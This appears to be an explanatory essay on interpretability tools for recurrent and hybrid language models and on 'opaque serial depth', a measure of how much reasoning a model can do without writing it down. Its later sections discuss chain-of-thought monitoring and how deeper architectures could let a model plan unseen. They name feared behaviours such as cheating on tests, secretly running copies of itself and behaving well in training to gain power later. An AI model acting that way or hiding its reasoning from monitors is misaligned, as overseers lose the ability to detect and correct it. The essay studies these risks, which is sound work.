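Gates also make patching results harder to interpret. Patching the state in one Mamba layer changes the coefficients of later layers, so those layers may keep or erase different information. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of the inserted information with changes in how later layers treat everything else. To separate the two, a researcher can repeat the patch while holding the later coefficients at their original values. If the patch raises the logit difference by 2 normally but by only 0.5 with the coefficients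 fixed, most of its effect depends on the changed coefficients.

Transformers have this problem too, since patching one attention layer changes the attention patterns in later ones. Barez and colleagues describe a similar problem in mixture-of-experts models, which replace each MLP layer with 8 to 256 or more smaller networks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and a patch can change which experts later routers pick. Research on transformer circuits has made progress despite such effects, so gates probably explain little of the lag in Mamba. Gates are more of an obstacle in an LSTM, where patching the state also changes the same layer's gates from the next token on.

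Information also takes a longer path through a recurrent layer. Attention can move information from token 1 to token 20 in one step, while a recurrent state needs 19 updates. In Mamba, these updates combine into a single multiplier per number in the state, so the length of the path matters little once the coefficients are known. In a nonlinear recurrent network, a gradient-based estimate has to multiply 19 approximations, whose errors can accumulate, while real patching avoids these errors.

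Recurrent models' reuse of weights at every step is a less convincing explanation for the lag, because transformers also apply the same weights at every token, and ROME's edits worked in Mamba too. Reuse does cause problems in looped models, where a layer runs again on its own output and an edit takes effect on every pass.

### The case for a compact state

A fixed-size state also arguably makes a model easier to inspect. Mamba-130M has 24 layers with 1,536 channels each and 16 numbers per channel, so its states contain 589,824 numbers, however long the text is. GPT-2 small, a transformer of similar size, adds 18,432 numbers to its cache for every token. Its cache is as large as Mamba's states after 32 tokens, and about 31 times as large after a thousand. Apart from its states, Mamba carries forward only the few recent inputs that its convolutions store. An investigator can save the states,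 compare them with those from another run, or swap them.

The best experiments on recurrent states rely on the state not being split into separate entries for each token. Zeng and colleagues redirected Qwen3.5-9B's answers by copying the states of three layers, and Paulo and colleagues changed the language of a story with a single edit to RWKV's state. With a transformer, they would have had to decide which tokens' cache entries to change.

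But these edits replaced a whole state or added an average difference to it, which doesn't require knowing how the state stores anything. Finding one fact among the 589,824 numbers does require knowing how it is stored, and a smaller state may make this harder if the network has to pack its contents more tightly. For example, linear probes failed on the small GRUs that stored symbols at different scales, but worked on larger networks. A compact state is therefore better suited to testing whether information passes through a layer than to reading what that information is.

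### Software, features, benchmarks and models

The standard software was built around transformers. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, lets people record and edit a model's internal activations as it runs. Manifund's *transformerlens bridge funding*, a request for money to redesign the library, explains that adding a new architecture took a lot of reimplementation and checking. The redesign wraps an existing model in an adapter, so supporting a new architecture mostly means configuring one file.

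TransformerLens now advertises support for more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. It has adapters for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, including a function for "effective attention" in Mamba-2, so researchers no longer have to build everything themselves. Support for hybrids has been slower. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, the online description of a sparse autoencoder, says that neither TransformerLens nor the SAE library sae_lens yet supported Qwen3.5's mixture of Gated DeltaNet and attention, though this may have changed since. Its author instead attached functions to the original model's layers to read their outputs, so the missing support made the work less convenient but didn't prevent it.

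Reading the recurrent state takes more work than reading a layer's output. To run fast, Mamba's GPU code computes the states for a whole text in one operation and doesn't save the intermediate ones, so recording a layer's input and output doesn't capture them. A researcher has to run the model one token at a time or use slower code that saves them.

Learned features have become easier to get for hybrids. In 2026, Qwen released Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. The one for Qwen3.5-2B-Base has 32,768 features per layer, of which 50 are active at a time. People can use the website Neuronpedia to browse Qwen's features for the 9-billion-parameter version. These SAEs decompose the residual stream, so they can show what a recurrent layer has passed on, but not what it is still storing for later tokens.

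| Resource | Recurrent or hybrid models it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 | Qwen3.5's hybrids, at least when the SAE's author wrote |
| Qwen-Scope | Several Qwen3.5 hybrids | Features of the residual stream only |
| WriteSAE | States in Qwen3.5 and Mamba-2 | Features change when the SAE is retrained |
| Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark | None | Tests only transformers |

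RWKV gets less attention, but Paulo and colleagues trained lenses and steering vectors for it in 2024, so such work doesn't require a standard library.

Results on recurrent models are hard to compare because there is no common benchmark. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso tested models on names, Sharma and colleagues tested them on facts, and Young measured the effect of replacing a write to the state, so their scores can't be converted into one another. The synthetic recall tasks on which Arora and colleagues trained several architectures come closest to a shared test, but the models are small. Barez and colleagues regard the lack of standard evaluation as a problem for the whole field, so it explains only part of why tools for recurrent models lag behind those for transformers.

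Another reason is that few leading models are fully recurrent. Developers tend to prefer hybrids because they report large gains in efficiency. For example, *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* describes a model with 80 billion parameters that uses three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. It performed about as well as 32-billion-parameter models that use every parameter for each token, with less than a tenth of the training compute, and it ran more than ten times faster beyond 32,000 tokens. Some of the savings come from its use of experts. A safety researcher who wants to study systems that people use therefore has little reason to choose pure Mamba. But hybrids also contain recurrent layers, so now that hybrids are common, the shortage of fully recurrent models is a weaker reason to ignore those layers.

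For Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, I'd put more weight on effort than on architecture.

Paulo and colleagues' methods needed almost no adaptation, and it took only two researchers to adapt path patching and ACDC to Mamba. Circuit research has also moved between architectures before. Barez and colleagues point out that it began with convolutional networks for images, and that researchers later developed many of today's techniques for transformers. Nonlinear networks do pose architectural obstacles, and until recently there were no large language models of this kind to study. The existing tools already run on looped and latent reasoning models, but the results are hard to interpret.

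### Measuring how much a model can compute unseen

The lag would matter less if people could always follow a model's reasoning by reading what it writes. Many models write a *chain of thought* before they answer, and developers can have another model check it for signs of misbehaviour. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that some misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task's tests, is often visible only in the chain of thought.

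A transformer's later layers can send results back to its earlier layers only by producing a token. Reasoning that needs more consecutive steps than one pass through the layers allows must therefore go through the text.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this argument into a number. They represent everything the model computes as a graph of simple operations on one or two numbers. (Complexity theorists call such a graph a circuit, which is a different use of the word from the one in circuit analysis.) Someone then marks the points in the graph that people can read, normally the input tokens and the tokens the model writes. If $f_u$ is the function that computes a readable point $u$ from the readable points before it, then

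$$\text{opaque serial depth} = \max_u\; \min_{C \text{ computes } f_u}\; \max_{\text{paths } P \text{ in } C} \text{length}(P).$$

The innermost maximum is the length of the longest path in a graph $C$. The minimum selects the graph whose longest path is shortest, so that a wasteful way of writing the same calculation doesn't count as extra depth. Only graphs of reasonable size qualify, because an enormous lookup table could otherwise replace long reasoning.

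Depth is the number of consecutive steps, regardless of how much happens in parallel. Adding 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but only ten rounds if each round adds the remaining numbers in pairs. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems, including certain planning problems, can't be solved in few rounds with a reasonable amount of parallel work. Depth could therefore limit what a model can plan without writing anything down.

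Nobody can search through all possible graphs, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on depth from the network as its developers built it. Their simplest example has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies ReLU, which takes two steps. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies ReLU, which takes four steps. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes three steps, so the depth is at most 9.

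For the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B, the same method gives $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ for a text of $T$ tokens, or 4,490 at the maximum length of 32,768. Doubling the text's length adds only eight steps. A program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues released does the calculation in seconds, but it misses some shortcuts and gives results about 28% higher.

Comparing models by such bounds requires care. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than others, because their program gave a bound of 4,096 for one such model and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But the first model had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while Gemma had 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens. Using the same program, Engels and colleagues later got 21,235 for the 26-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for the 31-billion-parameter version without experts.

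### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points one marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two tests for whether a point is readable. The first is whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the point's contents alone. The second is whether training pushed those contents to resemble human language, without strong pressure towards anything else. Both tests leave room for judgement, especially once developers train a model's written reasoning to be useful for solving problems.

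Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a stricter rule that a developer can apply before training. The point must start out producing text or other material that people can understand, as learned in pretraining. Developers must not add new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens, or change the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data. Training must also not send gradients back through the point, because this could turn its contents into a private code. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node-separated". For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and text length $S$, it is roughly

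$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right).$$

With 48 layers, a width of 4,096 and about a million tokens, this gives a depth of 48 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 4,080. Doubling the number of tokens increases the depth by about 1%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

Sheffield and colleagues also count any operation on two 32-bit numbers as one step, which lets them merge steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954 instead of 4,490. Since the bounds differ this much for the same model, it makes sense to compare depths only when they come from the same definition and method.

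Because the rule works before training, it ignores what training does to the text. If reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning unreadable, the model's NLS depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately and recommend measuring readability separately.

### How the architectures compare

| Design | How opaque depth grows |
|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | Layers × logarithm of the text length |
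| Mamba | Somewhat faster than in a transformer |
| Gated DeltaNet | Faster than in Mamba, but still slowly with text length |
| Nonlinear recurrence | Layers + number of tokens |
| Looped transformer | One pass through the loop × number of passes |
| Latent reasoning model | One pass through the model × number of latent thoughts |
| Model with lasting memory that people can't read | No fixed limit |

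It may seem odd that Mamba is so close to a transformer, since it carries a hidden state through the entire text. The reason is that consecutive linear updates combine into one. If $h_1 = A_1h_0 + b_1$ and $h_2 = A_2h_1 + b_2$, then

$$h_2 = (A_2A_1)\,h_0 + (A_2b_1 + b_2),$$

which has the same form as a single update. One can merge updates in pairs, as with the numbers in a sum, so 1,000 tokens take ten rounds instead of 1,000. Gated DeltaNet needs more steps per round because it multiplies matrices that mix the rows of the state.

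A nonlinear update generally has no such shortcut, so a path can run through every token as well as every layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for recurrent networks applies to this case but not to Mamba. The bound may be too high even for some nonlinear networks. Danieli and colleagues could reproduce the states of their LSTM and GRU models with three rounds of guessing and solving a linear recurrence. If three rounds are accurate enough to leave the output unchanged, those models' computation is much shallower than their step-by-step form suggests.

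For looped models, the number of passes matters more than the loop itself. Two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120. But Sheffield and colleagues warn about a variant in which different passes share one cache of keys and values. An early pass at one token can then read what a late pass computed at the previous token, so depth grows with every token. In latent reasoning models, a thousand latent thoughts would make the computation a thousand times as deep as a single pass.

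The lag in tools for Mamba and today's hybrids is a moderate problem for anyone who relies on a model's written reasoning. It matters more for nonlinear, looped and latent reasoning models, which can perform much longer computations without writing down the steps.

Ordinary scaling has added little depth so far. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that NLS depth in open models has grown with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters, and that current trends would double it every three to four years. Among open models with written reasoning, they found none with an NLS depth above 17,000. Kimi-K3, which uses a relative of Gated DeltaNet, is deeper than a standard transformer of its size, and they consider this somewhat concerning. They don't have the same concern about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although it also scores high. About 12,200 of its steps come from repeatedly normalizing small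 tables of 16 numbers, with no learned parameters, so the model could not hide a plan in them. The measure would be more useful if it gave less weight to such simple steps.

### Reading the reasoning or reading the activations

Sheffield and colleagues argue that developers should be wary of greater opaque depth because interpretability can't yet replace reading a model's written reasoning. Many of the actions that worry them most, such as secretly running a copy of the model inside a company or behaving well in training to gain power later, seem to require long planning. A model with little opaque depth would have to do much of this planning in text, where a monitor could find it, while a deeper model could do it in its activations. They acknowledge that some harmful actions take little planning, and limiting depth wouldn't protect against those.

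The evidence so far supports the claim that interpretability isn't ready. Decoding latent thoughts worked best when researchers already knew the correct steps, people need a long time to read attribution graphs, and probes need labelled examples. By contrast, another language model can read thousands of chains of thought without this preparation.

Sheffield and colleagues also expect deeper models to be harder to interpret, because they may follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people don't have. This is plausible, but they offer no experiment that tests it.

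The main weakness of the argument is that low depth limits what a model can do unseen but doesn't guarantee that its written reasoning is honest or complete. Sheffield and colleagues note that current leading models have considerable control over what they write in their chains of thought, and that training can accidentally remove signs of misbehaviour from the text. Greater depth would make it easier for a model to stop writing such things down and still act on them.

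OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Sheffield and colleagues report that its chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and that some reporting suggests it may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Its immediate predecessors may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Sheffield and colleagues think it could be two or three times as deep as they were. Outsiders don't know its architecture, so they can't tell whether greater depth or a change in training made its reasoning less informative. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish the depth of their models, which would at least narrow down the cause.

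### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, a *text diffusion model* from 2026, is a test of whether a deeper architecture has to be less transparent. An ordinary language model writes one token after another. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises them all together in up to 48 steps. It writes longer answers one canvas at a time.

Between steps, the model passes on the current tokens and one vector for each position. The vector is an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probability the model gives each token:

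$$s_i = \sum_{v} p_i(v)\, e_v.$$

A position can thus carry several candidate words at once, and the text on the canvas doesn't show them. If people can't read these vectors, the longest opaque path runs through all 48 steps. Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 608,016 for this case, or 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read the vectors, every step ends at a readable point and the bound drops to 23,571, which is only 1.1 times as high. (In practice the model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, so the larger figure would be about a third as big.)

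Engels and colleagues tested whether the vectors are readable by restricting the information the vectors could carry. At each position, they kept the probabilities of only the eight most likely tokens, or of only those above 3%, and made the rest equal. The modified model scored the same as the unmodified one on coding, mathematics and science tests. The model therefore doesn't need a rich hidden code between steps to do well on these tests.

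A short list of tokens could still carry a hidden message, so Engels and colleagues also checked which tokens were on it, using 800 user prompts. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of the tokens, even in the earliest steps, matched or resembled the final token at that position or one up to ten positions away. This standard is generous because about a thousand different tokens could qualify at each position. When the list was instead the eight most likely tokens, many in later steps fitted no category. These were probably noise, because the model already gave nearly all the probability to its first choice, but Engels and colleagues can't rule out that they carried information.

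DiffusionGemma's written output was also about as useful to a monitor as Gemma 4's. In one kind of test, the researchers changed something in the prompt that affected the model's behaviour, then asked a monitor to detect the change from the model's reasoning and answer. However, these answers ran over many canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes one after another, as an ordinary model writes tokens. Reasoning within a single canvas could be harder to monitor, and the researchers didn't test that separately.

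Two examples show what a monitor could miss there. Asked to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before giving its reasoning, the model first wrote 9, then worked out the reasoning further along the canvas and changed the answer to 8. When it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3, it sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the following numbers, and only then replaced it. Someone reading only the final text would never see the 3, even though it was a necessary step in the calculation.

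Sheffield and colleagues nevertheless class DiffusionGemma as a model with high opaque depth. Their rule excludes mixtures of token embeddings regardless of what later experiments find in them. Sheffield and colleagues want to classify a model before it is trained, and they doubt that such experiments will keep working on larger models. Engels and colleagues share some of this doubt. They attribute part of their result to a design that keeps the vectors close to word embeddings, and warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a larger canvas could make the vectors harder to read.

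A developer could reduce this risk by keeping the restriction on the vectors in the released model, since it did not reduce performance on the tests. The model could then pass on only a few candidate words per position, and a monitor could read them all. The monitor would have much more text to read, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after each round of training to check that the words still meant what they seemed to mean.
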